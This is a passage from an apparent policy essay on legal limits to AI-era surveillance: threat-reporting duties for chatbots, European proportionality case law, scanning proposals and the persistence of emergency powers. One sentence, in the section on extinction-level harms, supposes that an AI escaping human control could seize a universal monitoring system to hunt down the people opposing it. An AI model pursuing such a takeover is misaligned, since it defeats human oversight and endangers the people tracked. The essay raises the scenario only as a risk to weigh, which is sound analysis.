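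Geist's concern about innocent people follows directly from the base rate. The Tumbler Ridge case also shows a problem for supporters of a reporting duty. If Canadian law had required companies to report credible and imminent threats in June 2025, OpenAI could have obeyed it without reporting this account, because its managers had already decided that the account did not meet that description. A duty would have led to a report only if it had set a lower threshold, or if fear of penalties had led the managers to report cases they doubted. Either would have added reports about people who were never going to hurt anyone.

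Canada has not yet imposed such a duty. The federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill would require operators of large chatbot services to publish safety plans that include their criteria for notifying the police and data on how often they do so. Gowling WLG's *What Bill C-34 means for online service providers in Canada* lists these requirements but no duty to report. When a user expresses an intent to cause harm, the service would have to immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to crisis help. A new Digital Safety Commission could issue guidance on when services should contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*.

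On reporting, the bill is therefore close to what Geist recommended. *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but thought it fell short. In September she asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. An opinion article in the Epoch Times makes the opposite complaint, that unclear obligations and heavy fines will turn the companies into intermediaries between their users and the police. That could happen even without a formal duty to report, since a company that fears a fine has good reason to report when in doubt.

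The bill was still before a House of Commons committee on 5 December 2026. In *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), MediaPolicy.ca expected the committee to turn to amendments in the new year, so the rules on police notification could still change. As the bill stands, those rules would do little about biological weapons, because the bill covers chatbots that can simulate lasting human relationships and a specialised protein-design model would probably fall outside that definition.

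### How many reports a duty would produce

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for comparison. OpenAI has also not disclosed how many of the referrals concerned a real danger. Its regular safety reports, due to begin in early 2027, would be much more useful if they included that figure.

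Child protection gives some idea of how many reports a legal duty can produce. American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children when they become aware of it, but does not require them to search for it. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Over the same six months, governments made 794 requests to the company for user data, of which 28 were emergency requests.

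These totals do not show how many reports were wrong, and a duty to report threats would not necessarily produce as many. Software can recognise copies of known illegal images with very few mistakes, and those images are illegal whatever the user intended. Threats are harder to identify because a violent message may be a plan, a story or a joke, and the words alone often do not show which. If a duty to report threats produced a tenth as many reports as the child-protection rules do, OpenAI would send police forces about 70 a day, most of them probably about people who posed no danger.

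## Whether the intrusion is necessary and proportionate

A law that made AI companies report threats would in practice make them read more of what their users write. Whether a state may require this depends on the proportionality test, which courts apply to ordinary limitations on rights and, in a more strictly worded form, to derogations.

### The steps of the test

In spring 2020, Switzerland banned public gatherings to slow the spread of COVID-19, and a Geneva trade union had to give up its 1 May demonstration. The union complained to the European Court of Human Rights. Rytter (2025), in *Human Rights and Judicial Review in Times of Emergency or Crisis*, discusses the case, which illustrates each step well. Once judges are satisfied that a measure has a clear basis in law, they ask about:

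- Legitimate aim: the measure must serve a purpose that the treaty recognises, such as protecting health.
- Rationality: it must help to achieve that purpose. Fewer gatherings mean fewer infections.
- Necessity: no less intrusive measure would do the job about as well.
- Balance: the benefit must be worth the cost to people's rights.

Switzerland lost by four votes to three, mainly on necessity. The majority found it hard to accept that a complete ban on demonstrations was the mildest option, since people could still work indoors in factories and offices if they took precautions. The Court's Grand Chamber, its highest formation, dismissed the case in 2023 because the union had not first used the remedies available in Switzerland, so the judgment no longer stands.

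Judges apply some steps more strictly than others. Rytter argues that they should defer to the government on questions of fact, such as how serious a danger is and whether a milder measure would work, because the government has the expertise and the main responsibility for public safety. They should defer much less on whether a measure is irrational, discriminatory or restricts rights too much. He finds that European courts roughly follow this pattern.

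That pattern favours a government that wants to monitor people because of AI, since the main disputes are about facts and much of the evidence may be secret. In the British case about foreign terrorist suspects, Lord Bingham said that a responsible government would "err, if at all, on the side of safety". Rytter quotes this remark, which concerned whether an emergency existed. On the choice of measure, however, several judges in the same case expected the government to show why something milder than prison would not be enough. Rytter accepts that courts become stricter when a less intrusive alternative is apparent at first sight. DNA screening is an obvious alternative for engineered pathogens.

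### What "strictly required" adds

A derogating state may do only what the emergency "strictly requires". Rytter considers this essentially the same test as ordinary necessity, although it sounds harder to satisfy. The main difference is that judges ask whether the emergency forced the state to go beyond a right's ordinary exceptions.

The leading example is the European Court of Human Rights' *Aksoy v. Turkey* (1996). Turkish police arrested Zeki Aksoy in November 1992 on suspicion of helping the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, and held him for at least 14 days without taking him to a judge. They tied his arms behind his back and hung him by them, temporarily paralysing both. They released him without charge. He was shot dead in April 1994, and his father continued the case.

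Turkey had derogated from the right to liberty, and its law let police in the emergency region hold people suspected of group offences for up to 30 days. In Aksoy v. Turkey, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that PKK violence had created an emergency there. Aksoy's torture was unlawful regardless, since no emergency can justify torture. The government defended his detention by arguing that the region was vast, that PKK members knew how to withstand interrogation and that the group had foreign support. The Court found that the government had not explained in detail why these difficulties made it impracticable to involve a judge. Aksoy had also had no access to a lawyer, a doctor or his family, and no realistic way to challenge his detention in court.

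The judges contrasted *Aksoy* with *Brannigan and McBride*, the Northern Irish case in which they had accepted detention for up to seven days. Detainees there could challenge their arrest in court at once, see a doctor, have a relative or friend informed and insist on seeing a lawyer after 48 hours. Seven years after *Aksoy*, the Court also rejected a detention of 11 days, as Law and Pluralism's *Nuray Sen v. Turkey* records.

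| Case | Time held without seeing a judge | Had the state derogated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brogan* (1988) | 4 days and 6 hours | No | Violation |
| *Brannigan and McBride* (1993) | Up to 7 days | Yes | No violation |
| *Nuray Sen* (2003) | 11 days | Yes | Violation |
| *Aksoy* (1996) | At least 14 days | Yes | Violation |

A derogation therefore gained the United Kingdom a few days, and only with safeguards that Turkey did not provide. A government that derogated to search every laboratory in a city would likewise have to explain in some detail why it could not use warrants, and would have to let the people it searched go to court.

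*Aksoy* does not settle how much extra surveillance a derogation allows. Turkey's original 1990 notice covered privacy as well as liberty, but Turkey withdrew the privacy part in May 1992, saying it no longer used most of the measures concerned. Almost all the law on surveillance comes from cases without a derogation.

### Intercepting messages

In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights let an editor challenge Russia's surveillance law itself, although he could not prove that anyone had listened to his calls. The law required mobile operators to install equipment that gave the security services direct access to everyone's calls. The Court allowed the challenge because the surveillance was secret, could reach every user and left people with no effective way to contest it.

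Russia required a judge's approval for interception, but this gave little protection in practice. The Court held that whoever authorises the interception of a person's calls must be able to check that there is reasonable suspicion against that person and that less intrusive means would not suffice. Russian judges often approved requests that came with no supporting evidence, and some of their orders covered every telephone call in an area where a crime had taken place. Officers could also bypass the judge, because they did not have to show the operator an order. The Court called such a system "particularly prone to abuse".

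Two of Russia's other mistakes would be easy to repeat in a law about AI catastrophes. The Russian law allowed interception over threats to "national, military, economic or ecological security" without defining those threats. It also let officers intercept communications for 48 hours without a judge's approval. The Court accepts urgent procedures in principle, but Russia did not limit this one to immediate and serious dangers in security cases, and the judge could neither rule on whether the case had really been urgent nor order the recordings destroyed.

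A state could not scan messages to find unknown plotters if every interception required reasonable suspicion. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the Court relaxed that requirement for bulk interception. British intelligence had copied all the traffic on selected internet cables and searched it, and analysts could examine the matches. The Court held that the Convention does not in itself prohibit this, because individual suspicion matters less when the purpose is to discover threats rather than to investigate a known person.

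In exchange, the state must have what the Court calls "end-to-end safeguards":

- A body independent of the government authorises the operation at the outset, knowing its purpose and which communication routes it is likely to cover.
- The authorisation names at least the categories of search terms.
- Staff justify and record every search term tied to an identifiable person, such as an email address, and somebody else checks it before they use it.
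- Officials assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, from collection to deletion.
- An independent authority supervises the whole process, and anyone who suspects interception can complain to an independent body.

Britain did not meet the first three requirements. A minister issued the warrants, the applications left out the categories of search terms, and analysts could search for a named person without prior internal approval. The judges unanimously held that this violated the right to privacy, although the Court's press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021), describes the British complaints tribunal as a robust remedy. The ruling concerned a law from 2000 that Parliament had already replaced.

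These safeguards are harder to apply to AI. An official can read a list of search terms and ask why each is there, but a classifier has no such list because it learns from examples what a suspicious conversation looks like. An authorising body could instead approve the subject the classifier looks for, such as making a virus more contagious, and require independent testers to confirm that its error rate does not exceed a set maximum.

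*Big Brother Watch* offers only limited support to a government that wants to scan its own citizens' chatbot conversations. The ruling permits bulk interception against "serious external threats", and the judges stressed that such programmes mostly target people abroad, whom the state cannot easily investigate in other ways. The Court observed that a state may have less intrusive means of investigating people at home. Police can, for example, search a domestic suspect's laboratory.

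The Court also judges a bulk regime as a whole, so strong safeguards can make up for broad legal grounds. This gives governments room to design different systems, but makes it hard to tell in advance whether a system is lawful. A separate opinion in the case called for clear minimum safeguards and a stricter assessment. That approach would suit AI monitoring better, because a company required to build a scanning system needs to know the rules before a court reviews the system.

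### Keeping everyone's data

Russia went beyond interception by requiring internet services to store the contents of all messages for six months and their metadata for a year, to give the security services access, and to help decrypt messages. Anton Podchasov, a user of the messaging app Telegram, complained after the security service demanded the means to read terrorism suspects' encrypted messages. Telegram said it could not do this for selected users without weakening encryption for everyone.

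In *Podchasov v. Russia* (February 2024), the Court accepted that argument, which Russia had not rebutted. It held that the duty to decrypt was disproportionate because it would expose people who posed no threat and create a weakness that criminals could exploit. It noted that experts had called for investigative methods that left encryption intact. The Court also condemned storing everyone's messages and giving the authorities direct access to them. It said that general access to the content of communications without sufficient safeguards "impairs the very essence" of the right to privacy. Russia had left the Council of Europe by then, so the ruling matters mainly for other states.

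Two days later, the Court found a violation in *Škoberne v. Slovenia*, which IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law, also lists as a ruling on retained communications data. That May, the Court found that Poland's surveillance laws, including its general retention of communications data, violated the Convention. The Court has therefore objected to keeping everyone's data in EU democracies with working courts as well as in Russia.

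*European Court of Human Rights confirms*, from the digital rights network EDRi, argues that *Podchasov* makes an EU proposal to scan private messages for child abuse material unlawful. This is a reasonable extension of the judgment, but the judges ruled on a duty to decrypt, not on scanning software. For most chatbots, the part of the judgment about storage and access is directly relevant, but the part about encryption is less so because the company has to process the user's words in readable form to answer them.

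The EU Court of Justice, which interprets EU law rather than the Convention, has set out more precisely when a state may monitor everybody. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), campaigners challenged French and Belgian laws that made telephone and internet companies keep all their users' traffic and location data, which show who contacted whom, when and from where. The Court ruled out such general retention for fighting crime, even serious crime. It allowed it for national security, on three conditions:

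- The state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable.
- The order lasts only as long as is strictly necessary, though the state may extend it if the threat persists.
- A court or independent body can review the order, and its decision is binding.

France has since renewed its retention order every year. How much the conditions restrict a government depends largely on what "foreseeable" means. In *G.D.* (2022), the Court explained that a threat is foreseeable only once "sufficiently concrete circumstances" have arisen. As with derogation, the ongoing risk of an engineered pandemic would probably not qualify, but credible intelligence of a plot might.

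*La Quadrature du Net* also contains the closest European precedent for AI scanning. French intelligence could use software to search everyone's traffic data for patterns that suggested terrorism. The Court allowed this under similar conditions and added others. The criteria must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and a human must re-examine every match before the authorities take action against the person. For chatbots, the human review requirement would rule out automatic referral to the police. But the precedent covers only traffic and location data, and in *Schrems* (2015) the same Court had held that general access to the *content* of communications compromises the essence of the right to privacy.

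The EU Court has since relaxed its limits on less revealing data. In April 2024 it let France use retained internet addresses to identify people suspected of sharing copyrighted files, provided that companies stored the addresses separately from data that could reveal someone's private life. A government may therefore find it easier to justify a record of who bought DNA or rented computing power than a record of what people wrote.

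### When the harm is extinction

The last step of the test weighs a measure's benefits against its harms, and preventing extinction seems to outweigh any harm. Suppose a measure lowers the yearly chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, it saves 8,000 lives a year on average, without counting anyone not yet born. Even a reduction of one in a billion saves eight. This arithmetic would seem to justify almost any loss of privacy, and it could also justify detention without trial.

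Courts can be swayed by this reasoning too. Rytter writes that the weight of a right stays constant in a crisis, while the weight of the public interest grows with the threat. He presumes that once judges have accepted a measure as a rational and necessary response to a serious danger, they will rarely strike it down on balancing alone. If the danger is extinction, most of the limits on surveillance therefore have to come from the earlier tests of rationality and necessity.

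One reply is that a measure must still work, however much is at stake. High stakes make a real reduction in risk more valuable, but they are not evidence that a particular measure reduces risk. This reply rules out schemes whose supporters can point only to the size of the danger, but not a scheme with a small, real effect, because in the example an effect of one in a million is enough.

Requiring governments to try less intrusive means first helps, but less than one might expect. A milder measure makes a harsher one unnecessary only if it works about as well, and when the stakes are enormous, a small difference in effectiveness looks decisive. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is one in 100,000, screening DNA orders removes 40% of it, and sensors on every person would remove another 10%. That 10% is a one-in-a-million risk, or 8,000 expected deaths a year. The requirement does force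 a government to estimate how much the harsher measure would add, and nobody has a credible estimate for universal sensors.

The weakest reply is that the catastrophe is unlikely, because the figure of 8,000 lives already accounts for the low probability. Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging, in which large enough stakes make even an absurdly small chance seem worth acting on. The law avoids it by requiring a government to show that a threat is genuine and at least foreseeable before judges weigh the intrusion against the harm, however great the imagined harm. This threshold will exclude some real dangers, but without it anybody who could describe a route to extinction could justify any power.

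The best reply is that the measure may carry extreme risks of its own, such as permanent despotism, so the size of the harm it is meant to prevent cannot settle the matter alone. Suppose such despotism is a tenth as bad as extinction. A measure that lowers the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million then does net harm if it raises the yearly chance of despotism by more than one in 100,000. Nobody could rule out an increase that small for a system that watched everyone. Such a system could also increase the risk of extinction directly, for instance if an AI outside human control took over the system and used it to find the people trying to stop the AI.

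A truly permanent despotism, like extinction, would affect every future generation. People who consider extinction incomparably worse because it ends all future generations therefore have reason not to treat the added risk of despotism as negligible. Enormous stakes do not automatically justify mass monitoring, though it may still be justified. Erring on the side of safety is poor guidance when both monitoring and forgoing it could end in catastrophe. In *Big Brother Watch*, the Court recognised a smaller-scale threat to democracy, warning that secret surveillance may "undermine or even destroy" democratic processes in the name of defending them.

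No proportionality calculation can justify torture, which the Convention bans even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The states that drafted it plainly did not want the size of a threat to justify every measure. Privacy has no such absolute protection. The judges in *Podchasov* came close to giving it one when they defended the "very essence" of the right, but they qualified this by referring to a lack of sufficient safeguards, so a future court could accept broad access if the safeguards were better.

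### Four schemes under the test

The European rulings do not bind the United States, where many of the largest AI companies are based, but they are the most detailed body of law on monitoring whole populations. Applied to four of the proposals, they would probably give these results:

| | Sensors on every person | Scanning all AI conversations, with police referral | DNA order screening | Reporting by large data centres |
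|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it work? | Unknown | Partly; misses models that people run themselves | Yes, against people who must order DNA | Yes, for learning who is training large models |
| Is there a milder alternative? | Yes, all three others | Yes, scanning only for the most dangerous subjects | None that works as well | None that works as well |
| Cost to rights | Extreme; covers homes and every conversation | High; covers private thoughts, health and beliefs | Low; covers purchases by few people | Low; mostly business information |
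| Likely result | Fails | Fails if general; a narrow version might pass | Passes, with limits on records | Passes |

Universal sensors fail the necessity test because governments have not yet fully tried milder measures, so a court would not need to weigh proportionality. An Australian case illustrates how far the scheme goes beyond current practice. *Human Rights Implications of the Use of New and Emerging Technologies* (Bonnefont, 2024) describes Harun Causevic, whom police arrested at 18 over an alleged plot to attack an Anzac Day event in Melbourne. He spent more than four months in a maximum-security prison before the authorities released him for lack of evidence, and then had to wear a GPS tracker. Nine months later a judge ordered its removal because there was not enough evidence that he was associated with terrorism. A freedom tag would record far more than his tracker did, and would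 do so for people nobody had suspected.

Scanning AI conversations is the hardest of the four to judge, partly because the assessment depends on who does it. Human rights treaties bind states, so a company that scans on its own initiative does not itself breach the Convention. Once a law requires the scanning, or the police can search the results, the state has to justify it. A law requiring companies to scan every conversation for any sign of violence, keep all the conversations and refer flagged users to the police would resemble the Russian system in *Podchasov*, except that officials would not have direct access. Most of the people referred would also be innocent, unless reviewers first removed nearly all the false flags.

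A narrower law could be much easier to justify. It might require only the providers of the most capable models to scan for conversations involving help with a short list of pathogens, delete everything their software does not flag, and have a trained person check each flag before any referral. In *Big Brother Watch*, the Court recognised that intrusion grows as an operation moves from collecting messages to examining them, so software that scans a conversation and immediately discards it interferes less than an analyst who reads it. The government would still have to show that the scanning finds plotters whom DNA suppliers miss, which the published evidence does not yet show.

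Screening DNA orders comfortably passes the test of necessity and proportionality. It affects few people, the orders reveal little about their private lives, and the United States tried a milder version, voluntary screening, which suppliers could skip. The record-keeping is harder to justify, because the new American policy requires suppliers to keep records for at least eight years, whereas the European Court expects a law to keep identifiable data no longer than its purpose requires. A European version would also need a maximum period and a justification for it.

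Data-centre reporting raises the fewest privacy problems. Officials would probably find it easier to defend the duty to report in court than to show what it had achieved, because a report does not make a model safe. The legal position would change if data centres had to report what their customers were computing. Those customers include hospitals, newspapers and law firms, and reporting on their work would be surveillance of the people they serve.

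The order in which a government introduces these schemes also affects whether they are lawful. American DNA screening, for example, does not yet cover privately funded buyers. Until a government closes gaps like this, it will struggle to show that it needs to read everybody's conversations to prevent the attacks that screening is meant to stop.

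## How temporary powers become permanent, and when they end

Governments often defend an intrusive power by promising that it will be temporary. The promise can help in court as well as in parliament, because judges consider how long a measure lasts when they assess proportionality. Some temporary powers have ended on time, but others have lasted for decades or have officially ended while lawmakers moved much of their content into ordinary law.

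### Renewal by habit

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which granted new powers for six months. It let ministers ban organisations and exclude people from Great Britain, and let the police hold suspects without charge for up to seven days if the Home Secretary approved. The Home Secretary, Roy Jenkins, called the powers "draconian".

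Parliament then kept renewing the powers, usually once a year, and passed new versions of the Act in 1976, 1984 and 1989. The Labour Party voted against renewal for much of the 1980s and early 1990s, but in government it replaced the temporary law with a permanent one, the Terrorism Act 2000, which covered terrorism of every kind. By then the main armed groups in Northern Ireland were on ceasefire, and the danger that had prompted the powers was receding.

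The permanent law was milder in some respects. Ministers had let the power to exclude people lapse in 1998, and a judge now had to approve any detention beyond 48 hours. The requirement for judicial approval allowed the United Kingdom to withdraw the derogation it had made after *Brogan*. But Parliament raised the seven-day limit on detention to 14 days in 2003 and to 28 days in 2006.

Israel has renewed a single emergency for much longer. Its provisional legislature declared it on 19 May 1948, five days after independence and during a war. Since the 1990s, the Knesset, Israel's parliament, has had to vote on it at least once a year, and has kept extending it. A civil rights group asked the Supreme Court in 1999 to end the emergency. The court refused in 2012, noting that the government was working to replace the laws that depended on the emergency.

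Those laws help explain why the emergency has lasted. Israel's 1979 law on detention without trial applies only during a state of emergency, and so does a 1957 law that lets ministers control the supply of goods and services. Anyone who wants to end the emergency must first replace every statute that would lapse with it, including some that have little to do with war. If a government based DNA screening or data-centre reporting on an emergency declaration, ending the emergency would also end some rules that most people wanted to keep.

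### From emergency law to ordinary law

France ended its state of emergency but kept much of the power it had granted. After gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015, the government declared the emergency under a 1955 law from the Algerian war. Officials could order house searches and confine people to their homes without a judge's prior approval. The government could declare the emergency for only 12 days on its own authority, but Parliament extended it six times, and it lasted almost two years.

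France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, along with the country's derogation from the European Convention on Human Rights. Two days earlier, President Emmanuel Macron had signed a counter-terrorism law that put versions of the main emergency powers into ordinary law.

| | During the emergency | Under the 2017 law |
|---|---|---|
| House searches | An official orders them | A judge must approve them first |
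| Restrictions on a person's movement | Confinement at home for up to 12 hours a day | An order to stay within an area at least as large as the person's municipality |
| Who can face them | People whose behaviour threatens security and public order | People linked to terrorism |
| End date | Each extension had one | End of 2020, later July 2021, then none |

Parliament adopted these powers as an experiment that would expire at the end of 2020. It extended the experiment by seven months, then made the powers permanent in July 2021.

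The 2017 law was milder than the emergency powers, since it narrowed them and brought in a judge. It still went further than the law before November 2015, when the government could not have restricted a person's movements in this way without a criminal investigation. Yet someone who read only France's derogation notices would conclude that the country had returned to normal.

### A threat that is always current

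France's rules on communications data are time-limited but unlikely to end. The EU Court of Justice ruled in *La Quadrature du Net* that a state may order general retention of this data only while it faces a serious threat to national security. In April 2021 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, held that France faced such a threat, citing terrorism, espionage, foreign interference and the growing activity of radical groups. It told the government to reassess the threat regularly.

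On 20 October 2021, the prime minister ordered telephone and internet companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for a year. A new decree has followed each autumn, so the requirement has never lapsed. The government formally complies with the ruling because each decree is temporary and rests on a new finding of a serious threat.

A threat described so broadly can hardly disappear. There will always be some espionage, and a fall in terrorism would not remove foreign interference. A yearly finding that AI might help someone make a biological weapon would be just as easy to repeat.

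### The EU's experiment with scanning messages

The closest existing parallel to scanning AI conversations is the EU's temporary exemption for scanning private messages. In December 2020, a change in EU telecommunications law extended the ePrivacy Directive's confidentiality rules to messaging and webmail services. Several companies were already voluntarily scanning their users' messages for child sexual abuse material and grooming, and the change left them without a legal basis for doing so. A 2021 regulation exempted the scanning from these rules for three years while the EU negotiated permanent ones. The EU calls the exemption a "temporary derogation", meaning a departure from the directive. It does not involve the derogation clauses of human rights treaties.

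The negotiations outlasted the three years. In April 2024, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, extended the exemption to 3 April 2026, according to the *Statement of the Council's reasons* (2026). In December 2025, the European Commission proposed two more years. Parliament offered a shorter extension on narrower terms. Under its plan, summarised in the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, companies could have looked for grooming and previously unknown images only after a concrete report about a particular case.

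The two sides could not agree, and on 26 March 2026 Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228. The exemption expired eight days later, a rare case of a time limit on bulk surveillance taking effect despite the objections of most governments.

The gap lasted less than four months. Because the expired law could not be extended, the Council adopted its entire text as a new regulation, citing the importance of avoiding a "prolonged legal gap". Parliament accepted it in July with amendments that exclude any communication to which "end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied", according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that the governments gave their final approval on 23 July and that encrypted apps such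 as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt. The new regulation runs until 3 April 2028, by which time the three-year stopgap will have lasted more than six years, excluding the gap.

The law required companies to report how often their software was wrong. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives their figures:

| Company | What the figure covers | Error rate, 2023 | Error rate, 2024 | How the company counted errors |
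|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Copies of known material | 1.14% | 0.54% | Flags that human reviewers rejected |
| Meta | All detected material | 0.32% | 0.12% | Decisions reversed after users appealed |
| Yubo, a social app | New material and grooming | 20% | 13% | Flags on which moderators took no action |
| Microsoft | All detected material | Not available | Not available | Too little data to calculate a rate |

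These figures are the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of innocent users who were flagged. They are far better than in the earlier mass-killing example, where only one flag in 11,000 was correct, partly because child abuse material is much more common than plots for mass killing. Yubo's results are much worse than Google's. Yubo has the harder task of judging new material rather than recognising known images, and a scanner for biological weapons would have the same task.

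Meta's published error rate is probably too low. In 2024, users appealed decisions on about 76,900 of 1.5 million items, and Meta reversed 1,800 of those decisions. That is 0.12% of all the items but 2.3% of those appealed. If Meta had made mistakes as often on the items that weren't appealed, its error rate would have been about 20 times the published one. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the true rate is probably between the two.

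The Commission concluded that the data were "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the scanning was proportionate, but found no indication that it was disproportionate. It also found that the companies had ignored the standard reporting form, which they said had arrived too late, and that several governments had supplied partial figures or none. The available data showed that investigators had identified thousands of children. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament and a leading opponent of the scanning, objects in *Chat control evaluation report* that the Commission treated missing evidence as a reason to continue, although the burden of proof lies with the legislator. He is right about the burden of proof, but the identified children are evidence of a benefit. No comparable evidence yet exists for scanning AI conversations.

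The Commission proposed the two-year extension 22 days after it published this report. Renewal did not depend on meeting the duty to report, so missing evidence did not count against extending the law.

Negotiators are now trying to make the exemption permanent. They have provisionally excluded encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), but have not settled whether companies may look for new material and grooming. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that Parliament's negotiators want to limit searches to known material and particular users, with a judge's approval. The Irish government, which chairs the Council's meetings, was considering bypassing these negotiators and approaching the leaders of their political groups, though it denied having contacted the leaders. The dispute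 was still unresolved on 5 December 2026, and the next round of talks was due on 8 December.

### How Congress lost its veto

The US Congress gave itself a way to end national emergencies but later lost it. In 1973, a Senate committee found that four presidential emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933, and that they gave the president about 470 special powers. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which set the powers based on those emergencies to end in 1978 and made each new emergency expire after a year unless the president renewed it. The Act also let Congress end an emergency at any time by a majority vote in both chambers, which the president could not block.

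The Supreme Court removed that last protection in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about a student whom the House of Representatives had voted to deport. The Court held that Congress cannot change people's legal rights by a vote that never goes to the president for signature. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to comply, and now needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to end an emergency.

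In February 2019, President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Those votes would have been enough under the 1976 Act as originally written, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but only with President Biden's signature.

Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979, and more than 40 emergencies are in force. One of them, the 2015 emergency over cyberattacks, is a legal basis for the proposed checks on cloud customers. Nearly all of these emergencies support economic sanctions, so their survival is weak evidence about domestic surveillance. It does show that a yearly deadline achieves little if the person who holds the power also decides whether to renew it. A legislature that relies on a veto to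 control AI emergency powers would need to know that the veto is constitutional and have another way to end the powers if a court strikes it down.

### Powers that ended

Ten states derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights over COVID-19, and none of those derogations is still in force. Most ended within months, as Estonia's did, although Georgia kept extending its own well into 2021. In Britain, the Coronavirus Act 2020 limited most of its temporary powers to two years. The government ended some of them early, and most of the rest expired in March 2022.

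Pandemic powers were easier to end than anti-terrorism laws for several reasons. Governments published infections and deaths every day, so the public could see when the danger fell. Lockdowns restricted nearly everyone, including voters, legislators and business owners, and cost a lot of money. Few officials stood to gain from keeping schools closed permanently. Secret monitoring has none of these features, because most people being monitored don't notice and the agencies that run it find the data useful.

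The British derogation of 2001 ended because a court defeat and a renewal deadline together forced the government to decide whether to keep the detention power. In December 2004, the House of Lords ruled against the detention of foreign suspects. The ruling could not free the detainees by itself, but the power to detain them was due for its annual renewal the following March. Parliament had renewed the power before. This time, the government chose not to renew it and withdrew the derogation.

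Control orders, which replaced detention under the old law, show how a power can end without the state giving up much. The orders were milder than prison, but ministers used them against more people. Ministers had detained 16 people under the old law, and they placed 52 under control orders, including some of the former detainees, before a less restrictive system replaced the orders in 2011.

A court loss also ended one of Britain's broadest search powers. Section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000 let senior officers authorise police to search anyone in an area without suspicion for up to 28 days. London's police renewed their authorisation continuously from 2001, so a temporary measure covered the whole city for years. In *Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court held that the power lacked adequate safeguards against abuse. Police had used it about 100,000 times in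 the year to March 2010 without making any arrests for terrorism. In July 2010, the Home Secretary stopped police from using it to search people on foot without suspicion. Parliament later replaced it with a much narrower power, which police in Great Britain did not use until 2017.

The same summer, a new British government reviewed the 28-day limit on detention without charge. Parliament had raised the limit from 14 days on the condition that it be renewed every year. Police had not held anybody for longer than 14 days since 2007, and in January 2011 ministers let the higher limit lapse. The American power to collect call records also lapsed, about a year after the NSA stopped using it.

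In these cases something besides the deadline changed. The danger visibly fell, a court ruled against the government, new ministers arrived, or the authorities no longer needed the power. The cases are few and mostly British, so they cannot show which of these changes matters most, but they do suggest that an expiry date works best when nobody is using the power. A system that scans conversations runs every day and regularly produces reports, so its operators could always point to recent use.

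### Do emergencies damage democracy?

In the most cited statistical study, the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney compared periods with and without a declared emergency in 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016. The first version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), found that democracies were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The second, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), raised the figure to 75%.

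Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) gives the researchers' own account of their method. They used ratings from more than 3,000 country experts to measure democracy and identify 54 episodes of substantial decline or breakdown. They combined these with two sources on declared emergencies and accounted for other influences such as economic development and inequality. In the first version, 86% of the democracies in which an emergency coincided with a significant decline went on to collapse.

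A 75% increase is relative, so its importance depends on how common democratic erosion is. If a democracy normally has a 2% chance of starting to erode in a given year, an emergency would raise that chance to 3.5%. Most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage, but the extra 1.5 percentage points would add up if an emergency lasted for decades.

It is harder to establish whether emergencies cause democratic decline. A leader who already intends to dismantle democracy has a good reason to declare an emergency, as does a government facing unrest that might have damaged democracy anyway. The title of the 2019 version allows for this by comparing an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make it worse. Statistical controls can adjust for inequality but not for a president's private intentions.

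The effect on democracy also seems to depend on the type of emergency. Later research that separated emergencies by cause found democratic decline after those over armed conflict or mass protest, no clear effect after terrorist attacks, and some improvement after natural disasters. However, *Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, found that repeated natural disasters can cause democratic decline, mainly through emergency measures that are hard to reverse, and particularly in states with little capacity to address public grievances. An engineered pandemic could resemble a war, a terrorist attack or a natural disaster, so none of these averages applies to it directly.

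Data on declared emergencies leave out governments that never declare one. For example, the Israel Democracy Institute describes a series of presidential orders in India as amounting to undeclared rule by executive decree. The legal essay *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy less through emergency powers than through the growth of the state's repressive machinery and coarser politics. If that is right, a permanent monitoring system would be more worrying than a short declared emergency, and research on declarations would not detect its effect.

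### The ratchet and its critics

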